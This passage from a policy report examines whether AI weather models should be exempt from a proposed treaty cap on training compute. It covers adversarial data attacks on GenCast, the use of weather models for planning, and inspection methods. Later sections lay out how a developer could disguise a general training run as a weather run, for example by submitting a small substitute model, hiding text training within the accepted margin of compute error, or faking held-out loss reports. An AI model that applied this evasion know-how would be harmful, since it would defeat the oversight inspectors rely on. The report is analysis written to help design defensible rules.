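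Another defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training so that it learns to resist. Imgrund and colleagues expect this to be too expensive or to make forecasts less accurate. The cost matters for a cap. Their attack takes 50 rounds, each with eight passes through the network (two for each of four twelve-hour steps). If GenCast's developers had repeated this for every training example, the total would have been about 400 times the compute of ordinary training:

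400 × (10²⁰ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP) = 4 × 10²² to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The upper end is above the proposed cap. Developers would probably stay well below the cap by using fewer rounds or attacking the model only near the end of training. But a larger model trained this way could need an exemption, even though the training is meant to make forecasts safer.

Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of AI models unless the data sources can be fully trusted. Forecasting centres have gone ahead anyway. Mahendran and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for anomalies, adversarial training, and tests in which security experts try to break into the system. Much of what they recommend would be voluntary in Europe. Mahendran and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act doesn't specifically regulate weather forecasting, because issuing warnings is a matter for national governments.

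### Shared computers and skills

Computer weather forecasting has shared machines with weapons research from the start. The US Army paid for ENIAC to calculate artillery tables, and physicists used it for hydrogen bomb calculations before meteorologists ran their first forecasts on it. The US Department of Energy owns Argonne and Oak Ridge, where teams built AERIS and ORBIT, and Lawrence Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons and employs two of Arif's co-authors.

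This overlap doesn't count for much against an exemption. Weapons simulations mostly solve physical equations, as numerical weather prediction does, so a cap on training leaves them alone and an exemption would give them no extra computing. Skills are a better reason for concern. Engineers who train a weather model with 40 billion parameters on thousands of processors learn much of what they would need to train a language model of that size. A treaty meant to slow AI development would be keeping those skills in practice. The number of people involved is small, however, and they could practise on runs below the cap. (Operators could also switch exempt chips to general AI training, which is a question of enforcement.)

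### How much a larger model would add

Several AI weather models have public weights, so anyone who wants to misuse one can already get it. ECMWF says that its open-source software, computing services and training materials have made it much easier for others to build AI forecasts. An exemption would add only what models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP can do beyond existing ones. On present evidence, they would make slightly more accurate forecasts, which would be of little use to an army and somewhat more useful to a trader.

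False data could be a greater problem with larger models if people trusted them more. The networks themselves might also become more or less vulnerable to it as they grow, but no published experiment has tested this. Subramanian and colleagues' 15 models would be good ones to test first, since they share one design and differ mainly in size. Ueyama and colleagues' attack on GenCast took about 14 seconds per case, so computing time shouldn't be an obstacle. A more realistic experiment would put falsified observations through a full data assimilation system and compare the effects on an AI model and a physical one. Only a forecasting centre, or a group working with one, could easily do that.

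Military value is harder for outsiders to measure because armed forces have reason to keep their best tools secret. Governments negotiating an exemption could ask for exempt models' forecasts to be made public, which would remove most of any one side's advantage.

A cap on training compute would do nothing about the weakness that Imgrund and colleagues found. Training GenCast took at most about a three-hundredth of the proposed limit, and weather services already use models of similar size every day. Security tests before a model is deployed would address the problem more directly, whether or not the model needed an exemption.

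## Experiments and arguments on whether a weather model could become a basis for planning

One objection to an exemption is that a weather model could become a basis for planning. Proponents of a cap fear systems that can plan across many fields and act on those plans. Planning requires a model of how the world responds, and a weather model is a model of part of the world. If developers could train weather models with unlimited compute, one of them might supply the part of a general planner that takes the most compute to train.

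The worry is that a large weather model learns how the physical world behaves, and that someone could then add actions and a goal with little extra effort, producing a system that plans well in fields other than meteorology. The MIRI treaty draft does not make this argument about weather models, so it has to be built from research on agents, meaning systems that choose actions to reach goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) supply the main premise in *General agents contain world models*, where they write that an accurate world model is enough to work out good behaviour for "any well-defined objective", without further contact with the environment.

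### Planning with a model that has no actions

A planner needs a transition model, a goal and a search. The transition model is

s′ = F(s, a)

where s is the present state of the environment, a is an action and s′ is the next state. The goal is a score for how good a state is. The search tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the one that leads to the best score.

A weather model learns only to predict the next state of the weather from the present one, s′ = F(s). Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate, within a known error, of how likely each next state is given the present state *and* an action. GraphCast does not take actions as input, so it is not a world model by that definition, although it fits the looser one this report began with.

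The missing action matters less if the action is a change to the atmosphere itself. The planner can then add the change δ to the state and run the ordinary forecast:

s′ = F(s + δ)

A weather model needs no retraining to be used for planning. Researchers who study weather control use models this way, and their results are the most direct evidence on the subject.

### Steering Lorenz's three-variable system

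In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a drastically simplified model of convection, with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The solution traces a butterfly shape when plotted in three dimensions. It circles one wing, where x is mostly positive, then crosses to the other at irregular, hard-to-predict intervals. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to keep it in one wing with tiny nudges.

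The starting point was about x = 8.21, y = 10.09 and z = 23.86, where the equations give rates of change of 18.8, 23.9 and 19.1. Over one time step of 0.01, the state therefore moves 0.36, to about (8.40, 10.32, 24.05). The nudges in the main example had a length of 0.05.

One run of the equations played the part of nature, and the controller could see it only through noisy measurements. The controller repeated this procedure:

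1. Every eight time steps, take new measurements and update three slightly different estimates of the present state.
2. Run a forecast from each estimate for about 300 steps, enough for four circuits of a wing.
3. If none of the forecasts crosses to the other wing, do nothing.
4. If one does, compare it with a forecast that stays, and use the difference between the two as the direction of the nudge.
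5. Add the nudge to nature at each of the next seven steps, then measure again.

Miyoshi and Sun ran each setting 40 times, for 8,000 steps or about a hundred circuits. Nudges of 0.05 to all three variables, less than 4 per cent of the typical measurement error, kept the state in its wing throughout 39 of the runs. Nudges of 0.02 were too weak and succeeded in only 2 runs. Nudges of 0.5, about as large as the system's own movement in a step, succeeded in 21. Randomly chosen nudges did not work. Nudges based on forecasts shorter than about two and a half circuits also failed, probably because a crossing takes roughly that long to develop.

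Miyoshi and Sun used Lorenz's equations for planning, although the equations have no term for an action. They added a goal, the ability to change the state, and a search that compared three forecasts. The example also shows that the model in a planner can be tiny, so turning prediction into planning does not require a large network.

This was an easy case, however, because the controller's model was exact, the system had only three variables, and nudges could go in any direction. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) applied the method to another simple chaotic system, using only partial observations, and again avoided extreme events with small nudges. Both systems are much easier to steer than the real atmosphere.

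### Steering a simulated cyclone

Forecasting centres already have most of the mathematics they would need, because they use it for data assimilation. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) adapts the same kind of calculation to control by treating the goal as if it were an observation. The computer then minimises

J(x) = ½ (x − x̄)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − x̄) + ½ (r − H(x_T))ᵀ R⁻¹ (r − H(x_T))

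x̄ is the best estimate of the present state and P describes its uncertainty, so the first term penalises large nudges. In the second term, x_T is the forecast that starts from x, H picks out the quantity of interest, r is its desired value, and R sets how strictly to pursue that value.

Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, tested a way to weaken a simulated tropical cyclone. They used a physical model with a 5 km grid and no AI. The goal was to raise the storm's central pressure from about 955 hPa to 960 hPa. Once an hour for 72 hours, the method chose where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the eye. They tried six settings, ranging from one that altered nearly every grid point around the storm to one that altered very few. The storm weakened under all but the most restrictive setting.

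Some of the successful interventions covered less than 1,000 km² at a time, whereas earlier proposals to cool the ocean would have needed about 100,000 km². But each had to remove about half a gram of vapour per kilogram of air from the lowest 500 metres. For 1,000 km², that comes to

10⁹ m² × 500 m × 1.2 kg/m³ × 0.0005 = 3 × 10⁸ kg

or 300,000 tonnes of water, in a place that changes from hour to hour. Sawada and colleagues do not claim that anyone could do this. Their simulated observations were also far denser and more accurate than real ones. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control*, a 2024 paper on a related method, limits its approach to short periods and small changes, because chaos spoils the calculation otherwise.

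People could therefore plan with weather models before AI weather models existed. The search takes much less compute with AI models, because a neural network runs quickly and provides gradients.

### Gradients through GraphCast

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025), the gradients serve to find better starting conditions. Vonich and Hakim left GraphCast's weights alone and adjusted its input instead:

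xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − η × (gradient of the forecast error with respect to xᵢ)

where η sets the size of each step. They began with the ERA5 state for a given date, compared the resulting forecast with what ERA5 shows actually happened, and repeatedly corrected the starting state. They fitted the first two days of the forecast, then extended the period three days at a time, because fitting a long forecast all at once tended to fail.

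They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, on a one-degree grid. The ten-day forecast error fell by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In a subset that they optimised over 32 days, the forecasts kept some skill for about 33 days, roughly twice the usual estimate of the limit on weather prediction. However, the method uses data on the later weather to find the right starting conditions, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time.

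The calculation becomes planning if the target given to GraphCast is the weather someone wants instead of the weather that happened. The gradients would then lead to a starting state that produces the desired weather. Ueyama and colleagues did a version of this in their rain experiments with GenCast, described in the previous section. They allowed for preparation time by applying the change one forecast step after the latest observed state. But their plan is a single change, with no sequence of actions and no correction after seeing what happens.

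A plan made with one weather model may work less well outside it. When Vonich and Hakim put GraphCast's improved starting states into Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, on day four, compared with 86 per cent at ten days in GraphCast. Much of the improvement in GraphCast had come from compensating for that model's own faults. An earlier test had suggested that the improvement carried over almost fully, but it covered only one heatwave.

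*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) examines how to tell errors in a forecast's starting state from errors in the model. Making small corrections to GraphCast's weights improved the forecasts about as much as correcting the starting state did. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu-Weather as a check. They kept a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise changed only GraphCast's weights. This narrowed the gap between the improvements in the two models from 64 per cent to 10 per cent.

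A planning search through one network will therefore tend to find that network's errors, and a stronger search will find more of them. A second model helps, but the two models here both learned from ERA5 and may share some errors. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. In twelve cases, it used the Chinese AI model FuXi to find the small changes that most affect a cyclone's track over five days. These changes also grew strongly in a physical model and were in plausible places, such as nearby cyclones and the large pressure systems that steer storms. AI models thus capture some real sensitivities, although they miss the rapid growth of very small disturbances.

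All of this planning is about the weather, and it supports a narrow version of the worry, that an AI weather model could help someone design a weather intervention.

### V-JEPA 2: from watching to acting

The best evidence for the wider worry comes from a video model. In the Meta-led project *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of anyone's actions. They then turned it into a robot planner using less than 62 hours of robot data, which is less than 0.01% of the hours of video.

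The video network has about a billion parameters. During pretraining, the developers hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict a summary of those parts, in its own internal numbers, rather than their pixels. This let it ignore details such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

In the second stage they froze this network and trained a new one, with 300 million parameters, on recordings of a robot arm. For each video frame, the new network receives the summary of the image, the arm's position and an action, which is seven numbers for the change in the arm's position, orientation and grip. The network predicts the summary of the next frame, so it has the form s′ = F(s, a).

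To start planning, the user supplies a picture of the desired result. The computer generates 800 random actions, scores each by how close its predicted summary is to the picture's summary, and draws new candidates near the best ones. After ten rounds, which take 16 seconds, the robot carries out the best action, looks again and repeats the process.

Assran and colleagues tested this on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data. They compared it with Octo, a network trained to imitate over a million robot demonstrations, and with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia. They trained both further on the same collection of robot recordings.

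| Model | Reach a position | Grasp a cup | Grasp a box | Pick up and place a cup | Pick up and place a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, both laboratories | 100% | 65% | 25% | 80% | 65% |
| Octo, both laboratories | 100% | 15% | 0% | 15% | 10% |
| V-JEPA 2, second laboratory | 100% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Cosmos, second laboratory | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials per laboratory, so small differences mean little. The large differences show that a model can learn most of what it needs for simple planning without seeing any labelled actions.

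The robot's abilities were still limited. For picking up and placing objects, the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages, and they chose the camera's position by trial and error. They say longer plans are difficult because prediction errors build up, as they do in weather forecasts, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With ten choices at each step, there are a hundred possible two-step plans and ten billion possible ten-step plans.

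Could developers do the same with a weather model? Cosmos gives a reason for doubt. Its developers pretrained it on 20 million hours of video, but after the additional robot training it failed every attempt to pick up and place an object. A vast amount of physical data was not enough, and the way the model represented the data apparently mattered a great deal. (Cosmos was also much slower, so the researchers gave it only a tenth as many candidate actions per round, which may explain part of the gap.)

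V-JEPA 2's video also included tutorials and clips of people's hands moving objects, so the network could learn what happens to a cup when someone pushes it. The robot data were needed only to connect the arm's commands to changes the network could already predict, a head start that weather data don't provide.

### What weather data leave out

ERA5 does not include people, tools, companies or governments, so nothing in the data would lead a model trained on it to represent them. Its 28 km grid is too coarse to show individual buildings.

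Some weather-related data reflect human activity. Aurora's pollution data, for example, would have shown the fall in emissions during the Covid-19 pandemic. But the data contain only the resulting concentrations, which a network could predict well without learning anything about lockdowns. Aurora's adaptation to pollution and waves gives no evidence about tasks that involve people.

Training one network on many kinds of physical system, such as oceans, flames and flowing metals, would teach it more about how matter behaves. But the network would learn the effects of actions, as V-JEPA 2 did from video, only if the data also included something acting on those systems and the results.

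Even a planner limited to the weather would lack data on actions. The counterpart of the 62 hours of robot recordings would be records of deliberate changes to the atmosphere whose effects researchers can distinguish from what would have happened anyway. Few such records exist. The United States tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide in Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1981, but Sawada and colleagues note that the project never established a robust effect. The alternative is to represent an intervention as a change in the state, as in the experiments above. That relies on the model being accurate for states outside its training data.

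Another argument against the worry is that a weather model may not need enough layers to plan. Planning inside a network takes many computations in sequence, and extra layers provide them. If a single layer is enough for a good six-hour forecast, as Yu and colleagues found in two designs, training is unlikely to produce anything like planning inside the network.

I would not put much weight on it, though Subramanian and colleagues' slight preference for depth is only part of the reason.

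In the Lorenz example and in V-JEPA 2, the search runs outside the model, so the model can be shallow. Depth matters only to whether a network might learn to plan on its own. A weather model's training doesn't reward planning, because it rewards accurate forecasts and the model's output doesn't affect the data it learns from.

### The theorem that general agents contain world models

Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals with several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if its developers never set out to build one. People could easily mistake this result for support for the worry that a weather model could become a basis for planning.

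Suppose an agent can handle goals made of up to n steps in sequence, and its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. A researcher can then estimate the probability P of any transition in the environment from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a probability of one half, an agent that handles 51 steps at 90 per cent of the best possible success rate gives

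√(0.5 / (50 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.11

The researcher offers the agent a choice between two goals that it can't pursue together. Its choice shows which one is more likely to succeed, and many such choices let the researcher determine the probability. Agents that care only about the next step are an exception, because they can act perfectly without revealing or needing a model.

The proof assumes that the agent completely observes a finite environment with fixed rules. Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, and to somewhat less capable agents.

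Both results show that a capable agent must contain a model. The worry depends on the converse, that a system with a good enough model is or becomes an agent, and neither paper proves that. A chess program has to contain the rules of chess, but a book of those rules can't play the game. A weather model makes no choices, so the method can't be applied to it.

The remark about "any well-defined objective" is closer to the converse, but it assumes a model with actions and covers only objectives within the modelled environment. An accurate model of the atmosphere would help with objectives about the atmosphere. Richens and colleagues also mention safety researchers who propose passive prediction systems, essentially world models, as a safer alternative to agents.

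### Agents that use weather models as tools

A language model that can call other programs could get a forecast from a weather model and act on it. Google's WeatherNext 3 already supplies forecasts to the Gemini assistant. Such a combined system can plan, but the language model does the planning.

Suppose an agent has to decide whether a ship should leave port today. The full model has two parts:

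w′ = F(w)
b′ = G(b, w, a)

Here w is the weather, b is the ship's position and condition, and a is the decision to sail or wait. The ship doesn't affect the weather, so F needs no actions. If 20 of 50 forecasts show a storm on the route, a storm would cause $200,000 of damage, and waiting costs $20,000, then sailing has an expected cost of

0.4 × $200,000 = $80,000

and the agent should wait. The weather model supplied only the 0.4. The agent had to know what a storm does to a ship and what a delay costs, and then compare the two.

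An agent that combines a language model with an AI weather model could do nearly as much with a public forecast from a physical model in place of the AI one, but far less with a much weaker language model. A cap would therefore affect such agents far more by limiting the language model's training than by limiting the weather model's. An agent could also run a search like Ueyama and colleagues' to design a weather intervention, but someone would still have to carry it out.

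### What would have to be added

Turning a weather model into a planner for the atmosphere requires adding a goal, a search procedure and a way to express interventions, which researchers have already done with public models and little compute. Turning it into a general planner would also require data about everything else a plan might involve, such as objects, people, language and the effects of actions on them. Weather data would then be a small part of the training data, and the developer could probably have started without it.

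Training compute is a poor guide to when this becomes serious. Assran and colleagues estimate that training their largest video network at full resolution throughout would have taken about 60 years on a single A100, and that their schedule was 8.4 times faster. That leaves about seven chip-years:

7.1 years × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 7 × 10²² FLOP

At 40 per cent of peak speed, the total would be about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or five times the estimate for Aurora. The MIRI draft would allow such a run with approval. The robot arm fails to place a box a third of the time and is not a general planner, but its model was trained with far less compute than the proposed ban's threshold. A model trained only on weather data would have no comparable ability, even with thirty times as much compute.

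A change in the training data is therefore the main thing to watch for. ERA5 is far too small for a run at 10²⁴ FLOP, so developers who want to train at that scale have a reason to add other data. Ocean or satellite data would raise little concern, unlike text, computer code, video of people or records of actions. A model trained mostly on those at 10²⁴ FLOP would be close in compute to DeepSeek-V3, the language model that MIRI used in setting its limit.

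Researchers could reduce the remaining uncertainty with a small experiment. They could freeze Aurora's pretrained network, train V-JEPA 2's action predictor on top of it with the same 62 hours of robot data, and repeat this with a frozen network of random weights. If Aurora did no better than the random network, what it learned about the atmosphere would be no help in handling objects. A clear advantage would be surprising, and would be a good reason to test larger weather models the same way before exempting them.

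## Whether an exemption would hold over time

None of the five main models used close to 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, so an exemption from a ban at that level would mostly cover weather models that nobody has built yet, and its drafters would have to guess what those models will look like. The exemption could fail in four ways. Developers may start training weather models on text or images as well. Other sciences may win the same treatment until the exemption covers most of physics. Someone may call a general training run a weather run. Someone may also later repurpose a genuine weather model or the chips that trained it.

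### Weather models that read and write

Weather services deliver much of their work in words, so they have good reason to want a model that can write. *Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Weather Prediction* (2025), a survey, calls learning from weather data and text together a promising direction, and matching numbers to words a key difficulty. *Earth Science Foundation Models* (2026) covers CLLMate, a system that pairs weather maps such as ERA5's with written accounts to forecast weather events. *The promising potential of vision language models* (2025) uses old editions of the Shipping Forecast, Britain's bulletin for sailors, to study how well models that handle both images and text can write forecasts.

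Zhou, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Weather*, put both jobs into one network. It takes ten radar images of a storm and generates the next twelve, and it can also assess a radar forecast in writing, pointing out missed storms and false alarms. They started from Bagel-7B-MoT, a general model whose developers had already trained it on text, images and video, so they didn't have to teach it language. They then trained it on weather tasks for 20,000 steps with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Eight H200s would need two weeks at peak speed to reach 10²² FLOP, so this run probably stayed below the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval.

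Adding language did little to improve forecast accuracy. One common score divides hits (correctly forecast rain) by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. Omni-Weather scored 0.384, the same as CasCast, which only forecasts, and slightly below another forecasting model at 0.389. A version that wrote out its reasoning first scored 0.353, although its images looked more realistic. Omni-Weather beat its rivals on CRPS, the probability score, and Zhou and colleagues report that training on forecasting and writing together improved both.

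Developers can also keep the language model and the forecasting model separate. In *Zephyrus* (2025), a language model answers questions about the weather by writing code that looks up past data and runs a forecasting model. Neither approach requires a large training run on weather and text together, so a rule that kept language out of exempt runs would do little harm to forecasting at present. It would do more harm if someone showed that a large joint model made clearly better forecasts.

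### How much language fits into an exempt run

Suppose an exemption lets weather models use up to 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer spends 1 per cent of that on text:

0.01 × 10²⁵ = 10²³ FLOP

The European Commission's test for general-purpose models uses a compute figure of 10²³ FLOP. Ten per cent of 10²⁵ FLOP would be 10²⁴ FLOP, the level of MIRI's proposed ban.

| Size of the exempt run (FLOP) | 0.1% on text | 1% on text | 10% on text |
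|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | 10²² (MIRI's monitoring starts) | 10²³ (the Commission's figure) |
| 10²⁵ | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ (MIRI's ban) |
| 10²⁶ | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ (the EU's presumption of systemic risk) |

The Commission applies its compute threshold to the whole training run, so a weather model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that could also generate text would meet the test regardless of how much of its training was on text. A ban that exempted "weather models" would have no such test unless the drafters added one.

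What the text share buys depends on where the developer spends it. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens with 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A 1 per cent share would pay for a complete model of that kind, trained alongside the weather network. If the text instead went through the main network, which the fitted scaling law would make about 170 billion parameters, the same share would pay for far less reading:

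10²³ ÷ (6 × 1.7 × 10¹¹) ≈ 10¹¹ tokens

That is 100 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1.

An inspector couldn't find either share by checking the total compute, because the Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent in a developer's estimate. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as DeepSeek-V3 took to train.

Opening data files at random would not help much either, because text is compact. At four bytes per token, 100 billion tokens fill 0.4 terabytes. The 57 million snapshots such a run needs would fill about 17 petabytes, 40,000 times as much.

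It would work better to sample the training steps. If text takes up one step in a hundred, an inspector who reruns 300 randomly chosen steps has a good chance of finding some:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Checking how an exempt model was trained requires a complete record of the run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two tools that would help. "Training transcripts" save copies of the weights as training proceeds, and meters on the chips count their activity. If the meters recorded more work than the transcript accounted for, an inspector would know that the developer had left something out.

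Drafters could also exempt only the compute spent on weather data and count the rest of the run against the ordinary limits. A developer who wanted to spend 10²³ FLOP on text would then need the same approval as any other language-model developer. Letting a fixed percentage of the run go to other data would be a mistake, because the amount allowed would grow with the run.

Even a fixed allowance would permit more capable models over time. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, then four years from now a language model trained with 10²³ FLOP could match one that takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. The MIRI draft's limits on research would slow this but probably not stop it.

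### From weather to "physical systems"

The Commission's example of a narrow model is one trained for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems". "Physical systems" is broad, but that does no harm in the guidelines, where a model must also lack language and general ability to count as narrow. If an exemption from a flat ban used the same phrase, a model might qualify on that basis alone.

Researchers already build models with that breadth. McCabe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Walrus*, pretrained one network on nineteen kinds of simulation, including astrophysics, geoscience, plasmas, sound and the flow of thick materials. Soares, Vital Brazil and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains*, pretrained a model once on varied physics data and then applied it to new physical conditions without redesigning it. *A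 Multimodal Vision Transformer-based Modeling Framework for Prediction of Fluid Flows* (2026) models fluid flows in energy and propulsion systems. All of these teams could argue, as weather modellers do, that a neural network does the work of a physical simulation that takes a lot of computing.

The term "physical systems" has no obvious boundary. A video of someone dropping a cup records a physical system, so V-JEPA 2, a video model that its developers turned into a robot planner, might qualify for the exemption. A model of shock waves in metal, which interests weapons designers, might also qualify.

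The wider scope would also remove the limit that ERA5's short record sets on model size, because simulators can produce as many different flows, flames and explosions as their operators can pay for. Present physics datasets are small. *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (2025) describes a network trained on 1.8 terabytes of simulations, about as much data as 6,000 ERA5 snapshots of 295 megabytes each. But the paper claims that its network can give plausible predictions for physical systems absent from its training data. If that holds at larger sizes, developers will want much bigger models.

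Drafters could avoid most of this by listing the quantities an exempt model may predict, such as wind, temperature, pressure, moisture, air pollution, waves and sea ice, at real or simulated places on Earth. Such a definition would still cover Aurora's adaptations but would exclude Walrus, whose developers would need to ask for their own exemption.

### A general run with a weather label

A developer could declare a weather run and train a language model instead. Equipment outside the chips has limited ability to detect this. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that cloud companies can probably tell scientific computing from AI work by its observable properties, while *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists reliable classification as an unsolved problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) makes progress with a method that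 uses recordings of a chip's electric current to distinguish running from training across 17 AI models, and to separate both from ordinary computing. One clue is a dip in the current when the chip updates the weights.

Weather models also update their weights during training. These methods can show that a cluster is training a model, but an exemption depends on what data the model is training on. GraphCast's slow, irregular use of its chips might distinguish it from a language model, but a transformer such as Aurora probably looks much like one from outside.

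Inspectors with access to training runs would probably catch a developer that misused the exemption. Weather models train on distinctive data, which inspectors can check. Yu and colleagues used a public copy of ERA5 that needed no extra preparation, and an inspector could download the same files and compare them with a developer's. Few organisations have trained large weather models, so a sudden jump in size by one of them, or a newcomer with thousands of chips, would stand out. The trained model is also easy to test. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) lists WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark for global forecasts of one to fourteen days, and an inspector can also ask for a forecast of next week's weather and compare it with what happens.

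These checks would expose a clumsy fraud, but a careful developer could pass the test of the finished product by training a small weather model on the side and submitting it instead of the large one. Subramanian and colleagues trained such a small model with 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁵ run, and matched GraphCast on most variables.

Benchmarks are no better at exposing a mixed run. Under the fitted scaling law, taking away a tenth of the compute raises the loss by only about 2 per cent:

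0.9^−0.217 ≈ 1.023

That is about 1 per cent in RMSE, which an inspector couldn't distinguish from ordinary differences in design.

The small number of developers is also less reassuring because Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Huawei all build general AI systems, so they already have the text, staff and code for the kind of run the cap is meant to prevent. Inspectors can most easily check runs that use only ERA5, which is public, but most of those runs are too small to need an exemption. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably rely on huge private collections of simulated weather, and inspectors would have no second copy to compare them with.

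Inspectors would therefore have to be present during training. At the speed of the AERIS test, Argonne's supercomputer would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in eleven days, so inspectors who visited monthly could miss the whole run.

### Using ERA5's limits as a test

In the overfitting experiments, the largest run that memorised ERA5 instead of improving its forecasts used 2.25 × 10²¹ FLOP. A developer who asks for an exemption for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 4,400 times as much, should be able to explain what the extra compute is for.

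A developer could justify using more training compute in several ways, and inspectors could check most of them. Simulating climates for training data takes months on a supercomputer and produces petabytes of files. A kilometre-scale model needs kilometre-scale data, and longer rollouts appear in the training code. Simply making more passes through the ERA5 dataset would need much more explanation.

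An honest developer could still fail the test at first. For example, the projected AERIS run would go far beyond the point where the plain models overfitted, but the fresh noise in a diffusion model's training examples may justify that. So a failed test should lead to further questions and perhaps a smaller trial run.

Inspectors could continue the test during training by keeping a year of weather out of the training data and checking the model's loss on that year every 10²³ FLOP. If that loss stopped falling while the loss on the training data kept falling, the developer would have no forecasting reason to continue training. A dishonest developer could fake this too, by reporting the loss of a separate model, but only if nobody checked the reported loss against the saved weights.

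### What the weights and the chips do next

Suppose the exempt run is honest and the model good. Someone could still fine-tune it for another purpose, and under the MIRI draft they could spend up to 10²² FLOP on this without telling anyone. For a weather model with 44 billion parameters, the size the scaling law suggests at 10²⁴ FLOP, that would pay for

10²² ÷ (6 × 4.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁰ tokens

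or 38 billion tokens of text. It is about 1 per cent of what the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the Commission's example learned from, and too little to make a good language model from scratch. The danger thus depends on whether weather training gives a network a head start in other subjects, and nobody has shown that it does.

The Commission has two rules on modified models that a drafter might copy. One makes an outsider responsible for a modified general-purpose model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. It would be a poor rule for weather models because the larger the exempt model, the more compute an outsider could use to modify it without declaring the change. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

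The other, more useful rule counts the compute that went into existing weights towards the total of any new model built on them. If a cap used this rule, an exempt weather model would lose its exemption as soon as someone trained it on anything else, because the 10²⁵ FLOP already used to train it would count towards the new total. Governments could enforce this against a known company, but they couldn't do much about a stranger who had downloaded public weights. An exemption for very large models might therefore have to forbid their release, which would hurt the universities and smaller weather services that have gained most from open models.

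Reusing the chips is a more serious problem, because a language-model developer would gain far more from a large cluster than from a trained weather model. A laboratory would need about 9,800 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed to finish a weather run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. The same chips could then train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in nine days.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes limits on communication between chips to prevent large training runs. Chips could exchange data quickly within a pod of perhaps 128 chips, but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. A pod could still run existing models, but it couldn't take part in a large training run. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 128 H100s would take seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP alone. Inspectors would have to lift the limits for an exempt weather run, which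 would remove the safeguard while thousands of chips were connected. They would then have to restore the limits on the day the run ended. If the laboratory rented time in a data centre already under monitoring, nobody would need to build a new cluster for weather.

### Who would push on the boundary

Companies that build both weather and general models would have the strongest motive to misuse the exemption. A forecasting team would gain little from a label that allowed ten times more compute, but a company that could no longer train larger chatbots would gain a great deal. Most companies would probably obey the law, but they would also have lawyers look for legal ways to qualify, and they might sincerely want to sell a combined weather and language assistant.

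Weather agencies have little to gain from fraud, but they would still ask for broad wording. They can't predict which methods they will need in five years and wouldn't want to go back to an international body each time their methods change. Each request would be reasonable on its own, which makes it hard to stop the exemption from widening.

The largest scientific runs so far took place at American national laboratories that also do weapons-related work, so Chinese officials would have trouble believing that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP there was only for weather modeling. American officials would have the same doubt about a Huawei run. Under the MIRI draft, either country could veto the other's exemption. They might instead approve each other's runs without much scrutiny, since each would want to protect its own projects. Countries outside the Executive Council could not prevent this.

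Researchers in other sciences would cite a weather exemption as a precedent, probably starting with fields that the draft by Scher and colleagues already encourages, such as drug discovery. Some of these fields carry risks that forecasting doesn't. An exemption for "science" would cover models trained on biological sequences, which the 2023 US executive order subjected to stricter reporting.

### Six designs compared

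Drafters have several options short of excusing all weather models from the cap.

| Design | What it would stop | What it would leave open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
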